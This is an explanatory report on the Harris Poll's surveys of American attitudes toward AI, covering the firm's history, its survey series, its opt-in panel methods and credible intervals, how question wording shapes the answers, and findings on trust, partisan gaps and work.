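# The Harris Poll's surveys of American attitudes toward AI

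## What are the Harris Poll's AI surveys, and how are they carried out?

The Harris Poll is an American market research and polling firm based in Chicago and New York. It regularly asks Americans whether they use artificial intelligence, whether they trust it and what they think of the companies that make it. The percentages attributed to Harris come from several survey series, none of which covers all these topics. The series differ in sponsor, in sample and, to a surprising degree, in how much Harris publishes about the method.

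### The firm and its sister company

Louis Harris founded a polling business in 1956, worked for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign in 1960 and began the public survey called the Harris Poll in 1963. Gannett, the newspaper company, later owned the business. The Gordon S. Black Corporation bought it in 1996, and from 1999 it traded on the stock market as Harris Interactive. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, bought it in 2014 and sold it in January 2017 to Stagwell, a marketing group that the political pollster Mark Penn had started two years earlier. Penn is chief executive of Stagwell and chairman of The Harris Poll, and John Gerzema is the poll's chief executive.

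HarrisX is a different firm from The Harris Poll, but Stagwell owned both brands as of March 2026, according to Daily Research News Online's *Growth for Stagwell in 2025* (2026). Stagwell launched HarrisX in June 2017 from two Nielsen surveys of mobile and telecommunications customers, with Penn as chairman and Dritan Nesho as chief executive (Stagwell, 2017).

The Harris Poll and HarrisX collaborate on the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, a monthly political survey with Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. Stagwell (2026) and HarrisX's *Our Partnerships* credit both firms, but the February 2026 topline (a document that gives the exact wording of every question and the full distribution of answers) names only The Harris Poll (Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll, 2026). The February poll surveyed 1,999 registered voters. Most of the AI series below aim to represent all adults, so the Harvard poll's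 figures describe a different population from theirs, even on the same subject.

### The series

The Axios Harris Poll 100 is a yearly ranking of corporate reputations that Harris has produced with the news outlet Axios since 2019. Judging by the method note in Axios (2026), the poll covers AI through the companies it ranks and some topical questions that Harris asks alongside the ranking.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, commissioned the only Harris Poll series that focuses on AI in every wave, or round of interviewing. The slides in MITRE (2023) compare answers from November 2022 with answers from October 2021, and MITRE's *AI Trends* adds a wave from July 2023. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) calls the July wave the "second" survey, presumably because the 2021 answers had appeared only as a comparison.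 There seems to have been no later wave, since as of December 2025 MITRE's page on the series still listed July 2023 as the newest. Two of these three waves took place before the release of ChatGPT.

The 2022 slides also compare the public with 200 "tech experts", people who work in technology and follow it closely. These experts answered a separate survey. Even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

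The Harris Poll's *The Listening Project* describes a yearly joint venture with the Milken Institute, a think tank. The venture is in its seventh year, and its theme for 2026 was AI and work. The business leaders surveyed that year were vice presidents or higher at companies with at least $2 billion in revenue, a group that is hard to reach by any method. The 4 May announcement (Milken Institute, 2026) gave the sample sizes but not the interview dates, the weighting method or a range of uncertainty.

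Harris's own QuestDIY study, which it wrote up in the brief *Curious Energy Meets Protective Instincts*, is the least documented of its AI surveys. QuestDIY lets clients run their own surveys and is part of Harris Quest, a suite of research software that The Harris Poll shares with Stagwell's Marketing Cloud (Stagwell, 2025). The brief doesn't give the sample size, the survey date or the respondents' country. It mentions only a built-in panel that covers more than 100 countries. *Curious but Cautious*, a roundup of Harris research, attributes the answers to Americans, and an item in it on the 90th anniversary of Social Security suggests a date of August 2025.

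The brief and the roundup also disagree on how many respondents use AI at least monthly. The percentages in the brief add up to 54%. The roundup gives 48%, which in the brief is the share who use it "a few times a month or less". Somebody seems to have misread a line, but an outsider cannot tell who without a topline.

The weekly items in Harris's newsletter *America This Week* and Stagwell's column "What the Data Say" are the hardest to trace, because an item may come from almost any survey the firm has run. One April 2026 column (Day, 2026) combined findings on workers' AI skills from a report with the testing organization ETS, findings from a survey of technology managers with the software company Collibra, and voters' views from the Harvard poll, all without sample sizes. Harris has also run a general tracking survey in numbered waves. Wave 168 surveyed 2,112 adults on 27–29 October 2023,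 according to a Stagwell collection.

| Series | Partner or sponsor | Rounds | Sample | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris Poll 100 | Axios | Yearly since 2019 | Separate samples for three steps, described below | Axios |
| MITRE-Harris Poll | MITRE | 5–7 October 2021; 3–7 November 2022; 13–17 July 2023 | 2,037; 2,050; 2,063 adults | MITRE |
| Listening Project | Milken Institute | Yearly; AI and work in 2026 | 2,001 adults, 1,280 of them workers, plus 502 business leaders | Milken Institute and Harris |
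| QuestDIY brief | Harris itself | Once, about August 2025 | Not stated | The Harris Poll |
| *America This Week*; "What the Data Say" | Varies by item | Weekly | Varies by item | Harris; Stagwell |

### The Axios Harris Poll 100, step by step

To choose the companies for its 2026 ranking, Harris asked 6,226 Americans from 15 to 22 December 2025 which two companies had the best reputation and which two had the worst. It combined the good and bad nominations, counted brands and subsidiaries toward their parent company, and kept the 100 most visible companies. A company can therefore make the list whether or not people like it, but an AI developer that few Americans can name unprompted is left out. Under the parent-company rule, a mention of Gemini would count for Google.

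Next, between 13 February and 3 March, 18,523 Americans marked which of the 100 companies they knew, and each then rated three that they knew "very" or "somewhat" well on seven dimensions of reputation. Harris uses these ratings to calculate each company's Reputation Quotient, or RQ, which determines its rank. Axios does not print the formula. It reports 325 respondents per score, which looks like a minimum, since 18,523 people rating three companies each would average about 556 per company. Respondents rate only companies they say they know, so a young AI company's score reflects the opinions of people who already know it, and they may well be keener on technology than other Americans.

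Harris also changed the model behind the RQ in 2026. It kept trust, character and business trajectory, added "relevance", and dropped growth, innovation, values and good causes. According to Axios, the new scores differ from the old model's by 0.1 points on average. This suggests the change had little effect on the ranking as a whole, but individual companies' scores may have moved more, because rises and falls can cancel in an average. Technology companies might be especially affected, since innovation and growth were among the attributes removed.

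The Harris Poll put the topical questions to other people, surveying 2,028 adults from 9 to 11 April and 2,148 from 7 to 9 May. Axios describes these questions as covering brands and politics. In headlines from the project, an AI company's rank or score therefore comes from the February and March ratings, while the percentage of Americans who hold some view about AI comes from one of the two spring surveys. Because different people answered the two sets of questions, the data cannot show whether Americans who worry about AI also rate AI companies lower.

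### Where the respondents come from

MITRE placed its questions on Harris On Demand, an omnibus survey, which runs on a regular schedule and has several clients who each buy a few questions. This makes 2,000 interviews affordable for a client with five questions to ask. Respondents may also have answered questions on unrelated subjects in the same sitting, and MITRE's slides do not list those questions. The Harris Poll's *Harris On Demand* lists both measuring opinion and improving press releases and headlines as uses of the service.

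Harris interviews people online, which nearly always means using a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys on the internet. Members of an opt-in panel signed up themselves rather than being drawn at random from the population. According to AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, companies attract recruits by advertising the chance to earn money, have a say in new products and enjoy the surveys. Recruits enter personal details on a website, and the company later uses those details to choose people for particular surveys. *Online Panel Sample Quality* (Mercer, 2024) lists social media advertisements, mobile apps and customer loyalty lists as typical sources of recruits.

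In a probability sample, by contrast, researchers choose people at random, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being asked. For a 2026 survey on AI, Pew Research Center used a panel that it recruits from randomly drawn home addresses. Of the survey's 5,119 respondents, 189 answered by telephone, which helps include some people whom an online-only survey would miss. Probability sampling is slow and expensive, and most people Pew approaches never take part. The survey's response rate across all stages was 3%.

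Harris's panel is almost certainly opt-in. In the Harris Interactive years, the firm selected respondents from "those who have agreed to participate" in its surveys, according to ProPublica's *Body Scanner Survey Methodology*, the clearest statement available. Harris's current boilerplate is less informative. A typical example from autumn 2025, CUInsight's *Survey Method*, gives the dates, the sample of 2,078 adults and a figure for precision, then refers readers to a contact person for the rest. It doesn't mention recruitment, and a firm that had paid for random recruitment would be very unlikely to omit it, because it is a selling point.

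### Weighting and the credible interval

Harris then weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. The Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll lists all the traits it uses: age within gender, region, race and ethnicity, marital status, household size, income, employment, party, ideology and education. HarrisX says it also adjusts that poll for how likely each respondent is to be online. In its method notes, MITRE says only that the weights make the results "projectable" to US adults.

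Weighting can repair an imbalance only in the traits that go into it, or in things closely tied to them. This is an awkward limit for surveys about AI. Suppose that people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, schooling and income. The weighted sample will then match the census on all three and still contain too many AI users. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, argue that opt-in samples do lean toward digitally connected people. (Both work at NORC, a research institute that sells access to a probability panel of its own.)

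Harris expresses the remaining uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that it calculates from a statistical model and not from random sampling alone. For each of the two topical waves in the Axios project, the interval is plus or minus 2.5 percentage points at the 95% level. In a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin for an answer near 50% is 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, which comes to 2.2 points for 2,028 people. A random sample of about 1,540 would have a margin of 2.5 points. Weighting reduces precision and would be expected to produce a difference of about this size, but this is a guess because Harris does not publish the model with the figure.

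Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, reminded AAPOR's annual conference that the association's code allows such figures for samples not drawn at random only with a detailed description of the model and its assumptions. Harris's short method statements do not meet that standard. The firm, then Harris Interactive, used to avoid the phrase "margin of error", saying it was misleading because most sources of error in a survey are impossible to quantify.

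### How far off are opt-in panels?

Researchers can measure a survey's error when they know the true answer from another source. The most useful comparison is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), which checked six online samples from the summer of 2021 against 28 benchmarks, including high-quality government statistics. The three samples from probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 points, ranging from 2.3 to 3.0, and the three opt-in samples by an average of 5.8.

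If errors follow the usual bell curve, a credible interval of plus or minus 2.5 points implies an average error of about 1 point. The average error in Pew's opt-in samples was nearly six times as large, and the average error in its probability panels was also above 1 point. The 2021 results don't measure the accuracy of Harris's own panel, and Harris's weighting may be better or worse than Pew's. Still, the 2.5 points is best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

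Opt-in samples were less accurate than probability panels in every age, education and ethnic group that Pew Research Center examined, and especially inaccurate for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. MITRE's reports break the answers down by generation and ethnicity, so some of their most quotable contrasts involve the groups for which opt-in panels are least accurate.

The figure of 5.8 calls for some caution, partly because Pew runs a probability panel and has a stake in the comparison. Benchmarks also mostly concern facts about people's lives. Nobody has a true figure for how many Americans trust AI, so we can't assume that opinion questions have the same error as factual ones. Random selection also doesn't guarantee accuracy when so few people respond. Verasight, itself a survey firm, cites an analysis of 355 surveys before the 2020 election in which those with probability samples had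 an average error of 6%.

Since 2021, it has become possible for a survey respondent to be a machine. Langer cites recent estimates of AI-written responses in online panels. One team found signs of them in 6 to 19.6% of cases across several panels and in 41% in one, while another put the figure at 4.4% in Prolific, a panel popular with academics. Bilgen and Dutwin cite fraud rates of 15 to 30% as common, rates of 94 to 95% in some surveys that recruited through social media, and one case in which only three of 981 responses were real. None of these figures is specific to Harris, whose method statements give no count of the responses it rejects.

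## How does the wording of the questions affect the answers?

A survey's results depend partly on the answers it allows. Harris uses several question formats in its AI surveys, and most shift the results in a direction readers can work out from the wording. The effect can be large enough to turn a two-to-one majority into a near tie.

### Forced choice

A forced-choice question in the 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100 gave respondents two opposed options and no middle or "don't know" answer. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77% of Americans wanted companies to take AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to move fast to reach breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. Majorities in every generation chose the slow option, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers.

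The options pair slow development with success and fast development with mistakes, so a respondent who simply dislikes mistakes will choose the slow option. No option fits people who think companies can be both quick and careful, or people who would rather companies did not build AI at all.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about pace alone and let people avoid taking a side. It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. If everyone in the 63% would pick Harris's slow option, the 23% who picked speed must come from the remaining 37%, very few of whom think AI is too slow. Most of Harris's supporters of speed are therefore probably content with the present pace or have no opinion. This arithmetic is rough because the two surveys used different samples and took place months apart, but in both,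 far more people chose the cautious answer.

The July 2026 edition of the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) made speed sound better than the 2025 question did. It offered a choice between the US moving quickly to lead in AI, even if that meant "accepting some risks", and slowing development until there were stronger safeguards. Among registered voters, 32% chose speed and 68% chose to slow down. National leadership is a more attractive reward than unspecified breakthroughs, and "some risks" sounds milder than mistakes, which may explain why support for speed was 9 points higher than in 2025. The change of population and year may also explain the difference.

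The same July poll allows a cleaner comparison, because the same voters answered two questions about data centers near their homes. When they could say "neither", 25% supported one in their neighborhood, 53% opposed it and 22% chose neither. When they had to pick a side, 47% said a data center should be allowed near them if the company provided enough jobs, benefits and protections, and 53% said it should not be allowed even then. Opposition did not change, while acceptance rose by 22 points, which equals the share who had been neutral. The promise of jobs and protections probably won over some people, so the format is not the only difference. Still, the second result alone would suggest that voters were almost evenly divided, although the first found about twice as many opponents as supporters.

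### Criticism of the Harvard poll's questions

Critics have objected to the wording of the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll for years, mostly over foreign policy. An early case appears in The Intercept's *Harvard Poll On Renegotiating Iran Nuclear Deal Used "Blatantly Biased Question"* (2017). The poll asked voters whether to renegotiate the deal for better verification or leave it alone for now, and 70% chose to renegotiate. The question first described two opinions, neither of which allowed that Iran might be complying, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that it was.

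Dritan Nesho, the poll's co-director, told The Intercept that the question was hypothetical, withdrew this explanation in a second call, and then returned to it. He also argued that mentioning the inspectors' findings would have led respondents toward an answer. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the question's mention of a secret Iranian nuclear build-up.

Weigel (2023), in *Mark Penn's polling is driving coverage of Israel. But should it?*, collected complaints from rival pollsters. One, Will Jordan, said that without a "not sure" option, people whose views fit neither answer pick a side at random. Some results were hard to reconcile. In December 2023, 60% of respondents aged 18 to 24 said Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, and 70% said it was trying to avoid civilian casualties. Nesho replied that the poll covers subjects from all angles and publishes its data, and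 that HarrisX had accurately measured Joe Biden's margin in the 2020 popular vote. An accurate election poll is good evidence about a firm's sample and weighting, but it provides little evidence about issue questions, because the pollster writes the answer options for those.

In the student opinion column *Harvard Should Break up With the Harris Poll*, Bodnick added that one item combined two issues in a single answer. At least one of the poll's AI questions has the same fault. Stagwell's *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of voters thought AI more likely to "degrade society and create mass unemployment" than to create added value and productivity. Someone could coherently expect both higher productivity and mass unemployment, but the question has no answer for that view. The July AI questions are generally much better balanced than the Iran question, though. For example,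 the one on pace has no introduction and gives each side a single sentence.

### Agree/disagree questions

MITRE's November 2022 survey included eight questions that each asked how strongly respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement. MITRE reported that 82% agreed strongly or somewhat that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection".

The agree-or-disagree format is open to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers can measure it by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving the two halves opposite versions of the same statement. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest hold the view. Then *a* + *p*(1 − *a*) will agree with the statement and *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) with its opposite. The two shares add up to 1 + *a*, so the amount above 100% is the share of people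 who agree with anything.

In 2023, Hill and Roberts ran experiments using yes-or-no questions about conspiracy theories and misinformation. According to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, which summarizes their work, acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, could raise the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than 50%. The effect was largest among younger people, people with little education, and those who were very liberal or very conservative.

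Acquiescence is unlikely to have inflated MITRE's regulation result by 50%, because it distorts small shares more than large ones. If 10% of respondents agreed with everything, the formula would lower that result only from 82% to 80%. It would lower the 48% who agreed that today's AI is "safe and secure" to 42%, and the 37% who were comfortable with government agencies using AI for decisions that affect them to 30%. The 10% is hypothetical, but acquiescence on the last two questions would make Americans look more trusting of AI than they are, so correcting for it would strengthen MITRE's conclusion that the public distrusts AI.

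The phrase about consumer protection also gives respondents a reason to agree without mentioning drawbacks, such as slower or more expensive products. In a British experiment, the polling firm YouGov randomly divided respondents into groups and asked them differently worded questions about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. Wording that favored leaving shifted the result by 18 points from the neutral version, and wording that favored staying shifted it by 13. MITRE's phrase is milder than a deliberately leading question, so its effect is presumably smaller. Support for regulation also doesn't depend on the phrase. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found in 2026 that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

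### Statements that few people would reject

Some statements attract agreement because few people would defend the opposite. In the 2026 survey by the Milken Institute and Harris, 83% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, agreed that preparing the workforce for AI should transcend partisan politics. Disagreeing would have meant saying that the issue should be partisan.

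The statement is about how politicians should behave, and people with opposite plans for the workforce could all agree with it. When voters in the July Harvard poll had to choose between competing goals, the parties differed, with 73% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanting to slow AI down. Both are clear majorities, so the parties do agree to some extent on AI, but the 83% is poor evidence of that.

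Adding a condition to a statement can also make it hard to reject. The Milken Institute reported that 69% of workers believed AI can create more opportunities than it eliminates "with the right approach". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June 2026 what AI will do to the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, only 5% expected more jobs and 71% expected fewer. Opportunities are not quite the same as jobs, and workers are only part of the adult population, but the difference is probably mostly because the first question asked what could happen if all went well and the second asked what will happen.

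### Importance and concern without a trade-off

MITRE also asked how important each of five principles would be for an "AI Bill of Rights". The shares who answered "very" or "somewhat" important ranged from 88%, for protection against discrimination by algorithms, to 92%, for protection from unsafe or ineffective systems. Respondents could rate every principle as important, so the results can't show which principles people would keep if they had to choose, or what they would give up for any of them.

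The preceding question may have increased support for the protections. It asked whether respondents knew that President Biden and the White House had announced a blueprint of "basic protections that Americans should have". Only 28% did, so most people learned of the blueprint from the survey, in words that already recommended it. Biden's name doesn't seem to have put Republicans off, since 94% of them rated protection from unsafe systems as important, compared with 93% of Democrats. This suggests that the support is sincere, but it isn't evidence that the support is strong.

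Wording affects answers about concern in a similar way. In the same survey, between 62% and 78% of people were very or somewhat concerned about each of five risks, with malicious use causing the most concern. A month later, Pew Research Center asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, and 38% were more concerned, 15% were more excited and 46% were equally both. The results are compatible, since 84% in the Pew survey felt at least as much concern as excitement, even though concern outweighed excitement for only 38%.

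### A neutral middle and an unusually positive result

QuestDIY used a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The Harris Poll reported that 18% felt very positive about AI, 30% somewhat positive, 25% neutral, 16% somewhat negative and 10% very negative. People with mixed feelings or no opinion can choose the neutral option, which lowers both the positive and negative shares. Among those who gave a positive or negative answer, about 65% were positive.

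Most other surveys have had very different results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected it to do more good than harm.

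Not every recent survey agrees. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported a HarrisX poll in which 56% viewed AI favorably and 36% unfavorably. The polling firm Echelon Insights found 53% favorable and 40% unfavorable in its *July 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026), and Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* put the favorable share at 49%. NBC News (2026) and Fox News asked similar questions but found respondents in other ways, so their surveys make it possible to test why the results differ.

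| Survey | Respondents | Question | Positive | Middle, unsure or no answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestDIY, about August 2025 | Online panel, number not stated | How people "feel about AI" (Harris's paraphrase), from very positive to very negative | 48% | 25% | 26% |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters, by telephone and text message | "Rate your feelings" toward "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", from very positive to very negative | 26% | 28% | 46% |
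| Fox News, 17–20 April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Favorable or unfavorable opinion (exact wording not given) | 43% | 3% | 54% |
| HarrisX, July 2026 | 2,011 registered voters | Favorable or unfavorable view (exact wording not given) | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Echelon Insights, 29 July–4 August 2026 | 2,015 adults | "How would you describe your overall impression of artificial intelligence?" | 53% | 7% | 40% |
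| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults, probability sample | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned | 9% | 38% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability sample | Whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be positive or negative | 16% | 44% | 40% |

The surveys' dates explain very little of the difference between their results. Pew Research Center found almost no change in opinion after QuestDIY, the oldest survey in the table, with 50% more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later. The HarrisX and Echelon results also came after the negative ones from NBC and Fox.

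Question wording explains much of the gap between Pew's results and the other polls'. Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a person can like a technology and still worry about its spread. Echelon's respondents were less enthusiastic when they had to call AI an opportunity or a threat, with 44% choosing opportunity, 37% choosing threat, and 19% unsure. HarrisX found 56% favorable toward AI in the same month that 57% in the Harvard poll thought AI was more likely to degrade society and destroy jobs than to add value. If both figures are right for registered voters, at least 13% of them hold both views, and the overlap may be much larger.

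The question cannot easily explain QuestDIY's result, however. NBC used the same five-point scale and found nearly the same share of neutral people, but its positive and negative shares were almost the reverse of Harris's. The remaining explanation is the context in which each survey asked about AI. NBC listed AI among politicians, political parties, the immigration agency ICE and Iran, which may have made people think of AI as a political issue. Harris asked about AI alongside shopping, work and wellbeing, where it is more like a product.

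The remaining difference most likely comes from the samples. The Harvard poll, which HarrisX helps run, recruits from opt-in panels, according to its own description, and QuestDIY and the HarrisX poll probably did too. Echelon's programming notes show that its respondents answered on a screen, and they were most likely panel members as well. Roser deliberately excluded opt-in surveys, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it asked the same question of its probability panel. The conclusion "No matter how you ask" is therefore based on probability samples.

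There are some signs that online panels contain too many AI users, which could make them look more positive. In Echelon's sample, 41% had used Google's Gemini in the past year, while 24% told Pew Research Center in February that they ever use it, although five months of growth and the different wording could explain part of the difference. But an excess of users can't explain all of the 22-point gap between QuestDIY and NBC. In the July Harvard poll, 57% of voters used AI, and 42% of these users wanted the US to move quickly, which implies about 19% among non-users. Because the two groups differ by 23 points, a sample with 20 points too many users would shift the total by less than 5 points. Even if users and non-users differed twice as much in their general feelings about AI, the shift would be about 9 points. To explain the rest of the gap, panel members would have to be more positive than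 other Americans who use AI just as much, or the setting of the question would have to matter a lot.

The table shows roughly how much question wording and survey method affect the results. Among the surveys by Pew, NBC and Fox, which did not rely on opt-in panels, the positive share ranges from 9% to 43% depending on the question. On similar questions, the online surveys are 10 to 22 points more positive, enough to change which side leads. QuestDIY's 48% is best read as the top of the plausible range for the share of Americans who feel positive about AI, and NBC's 26% on the same scale is probably closer to the true share.

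## What have the surveys found, and which changes are real?

Two Harris percentages from different years show a trend only if the firm put the same question to the same kind of people. In July 2023, 52% of employed people in MITRE's survey were worried that AI would replace their jobs. In the spring of 2026, between 33% and 42% of each generation expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, according to Axios. These figures don't show that worry about work has eased, because Harris asked workers about losing their own jobs in 2023 and asked all adults about people like themselves in 2026.

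Answers to a repeated question suggest the opposite trend. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which telephones a random sample of Americans, has asked employed people three times how concerned they are that AI may make their jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's 2023 figure is less than half of MITRE's from two months later, so measuring change from one firm's result to the other's would be even more misleading.

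### Concern and trust from 2021 to 2023

The surveys Harris ran for MITRE are its clearest repeated series on AI. They ended in July 2023, so they don't describe opinion today. The table lists the questions for which MITRE published two results. "AI assurance" means checks that an AI system does its job without unacceptable risks.

| Share of US adults | October 2021 | November 2022 | July 2023 | Change in points |
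|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about malicious use of AI | 82% | 78% | – | −4 |
| Concerned about lack of transparency | 79% | 69% | – | −10 |
| Concerned about AI controlling core infrastructure, such as water and electricity | 77% | 63% | – | −14 |
| Concerned about AI controlling autonomous vehicles | 76% | 64% | – | −12 |
| Concerned about AI creating or expanding social bias | 73% | 62% | – | −11 |
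| Agree that today's AI is safe and secure | – | 48% | 39% | −9 |
| Agree that AI's main purpose is to help consumers | – | 71% | 64% | −7 |
| Agree that AI is ready for critical defense uses | – | 54% | 46% | −8 |
| Agree that industry should invest more in AI assurance | – | 70% | 81% | +11 |

Testing whether a change between two waves is larger than chance would produce requires the uncertainty of the difference between them. Each MITRE wave had about 2,050 respondents. Harris states a credible interval of plus or minus 2.5 points for a sample of similar size, so it is fair to assume the same interval here. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the uncertainty of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points.

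The 9-point fall in the share who thought AI safe and secure is far outside that range, and so are most of the other changes. The 4-point fall in concern about malicious use is barely outside it. The range is somewhat narrower for shares near 80%, like this one, than for shares near 50%, but MITRE rounds its figures, so the unrounded fall could be as small as 3 points.

The larger errors of opt-in panels matter less for changes than for levels. If Harris's panel made Americans look 6 points too trusting in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one result from the other would remove the error. It would distort the trend only if the panel changed in the eight months between the waves. MITRE's finding that trust fell is therefore more reliable than its estimates of the levels, 48% and 39%.

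It is less certain what the changes mean. Concern about four quite different risks fell by 10 to 14 points between 2021 and 2022. It is hard to think of an event that would have reassured people equally about power grids and social bias, but a difference in the questionnaire could have lowered concern about all four risks. In 2022, respondents answered eight agree/disagree questions before the questions about risks, and MITRE's slides do not show what came first in 2021.

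The release of ChatGPT between the waves is an obvious possible cause of the fall in trust. But some respondents may have been judging a different technology rather than changing their minds, because the statement was about "today's AI technologies", which may have meant streaming recommendations to them in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. Comfort with one specific use, driverless taxis, hardly changed over the same months, going from 52% to 51% in Gen Z, from 53% to 51% among millennials, from 33% to 32% in Gen X and from 17% to 20% among baby boomers.

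The two halves of the table contain different questions, so together they don't show that fear of AI subsided and then returned. Some of the July 2023 questions resemble earlier ones but aren't the same. Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* reports that 66% were concerned in 2023 about harm to disadvantaged populations, which is not a 4-point rise from the 62% who were concerned about social bias in 2022. MITRE has also mixed up the waves on its page about the series, where the introduction assigns the 39% to November 2022 and the list of findings correctly assigns it to July 2023.

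### Republicans and Democrats

The most striking change in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 is the wider partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score. Republicans scored the company 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall that year, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

Harris states no uncertainty for scores split by party, so any estimate of it rests on assumptions. Axios (2024) reports 325 respondents per company, the same figure as in 2026. If 30% of them are Republicans and 30% are Democrats, each party has about 100 respondents. If individual respondents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each party's average is 20/√100, or 2 points. The 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points for the gap between the parties in one year (1.96 × √(2² + 2²))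 and about 7.8 points for a change in that gap between two years (1.96 × √(4 × 2²)).

OpenAI's gap widened by 11 points, which is more than 7.8. That result would hold even if the scores were much more spread out, up to a standard deviation of about 28, which is roughly what respondents would produce by scattering their scores evenly over the whole scale. Anthropic's measured gap is 1 point, but the true gap could easily be zero or 5 points.

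The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) provides a rough check on the assumed spread. The average partisan gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points. Under the assumptions above, chance alone would produce an average gap of about that size even if the parties agreed completely about every company. The real spread is therefore unlikely to be much wider than 20 points.

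OpenAI's result still needs some discounting because Axios singled it out as the leading example. Even if no gap had really changed, the largest apparent shift toward Republicans would average about 6 points among ten companies and about 10 points among 100. Similar shifts at other companies are better evidence of a real change. Axios lists TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X as having wider gaps than before, and Harris's John Gerzema said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

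The change of formula in 2026 is a more serious problem. Harris reported an average difference of 0.1 points for companies' overall scores, not for the gaps between parties. Suppose the four attributes Harris dropped were four of the nine dimensions in the 2024 formula, and that Republicans and Democrats agreed about OpenAI on those four but differed by 12 points on each of the other five. With equal weights, the old formula would have given a gap of about 7 points instead of 12, and the change since 2024 would no longer exceed the margin of 7.8.

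That example is deliberately extreme, and nothing suggests that opinion divided so neatly. Harris could settle the matter by publishing the 2026 party scores under both formulas. It can presumably calculate them, since it compared the overall scores. The description of the change is also incomplete. Dropping four of the nine dimensions and adding a new one should leave six, but Axios says there are seven.

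The people who rate OpenAI may also have changed. Respondents score only companies they know. If OpenAI became better known between 2024 and 2026, its later raters would include more people with little interest in technology. Some of the partisan difference could already have existed in 2024 among people who didn't yet know enough about the company to rate it.

In the separate spring surveys, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to expect harm to careers and wages, at 40% compared with 32% of Republicans. If each party again makes up 30% of a sample of about 2,000, the margin of error for a difference between them is about 6.5 points, so both differences are probably real.

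However, people's memory of how their opinion changed is a poor substitute for asking for their opinion at two different times. The 44% and 35% also can't show which way either party moved overall without the shares whose opinion became more negative. Gallup and Bentley University asked the same questions in 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35%, the largest fall in any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting.

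There is much stronger evidence that the parties now differ on AI than that Republicans have warmed to it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap too wide to be due to sampling error.

### Work

Harris's 2026 survey with the Milken Institute has the most detailed findings on work, but they come from a single round, so they can't show a trend. The Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), a newsletter by two Harris strategists, reports that 68% of workers said they were navigating the AI transition largely on their own. It also reports that 64% of workers believed they would have no meaningful support if they lost their job to AI, and 66% of business leaders agreed.

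Workers also reported what their employers had done in the previous twelve months, which is more reliable evidence than whether they felt alone. According to the newsletter, 41% had received no support with AI, and the figure was 58% among Gen X and baby boomer workers. The most common form of help was access to AI tools, at 32%, while 22% had received formal training and 16% had received transparent communication about how AI would affect their roles.

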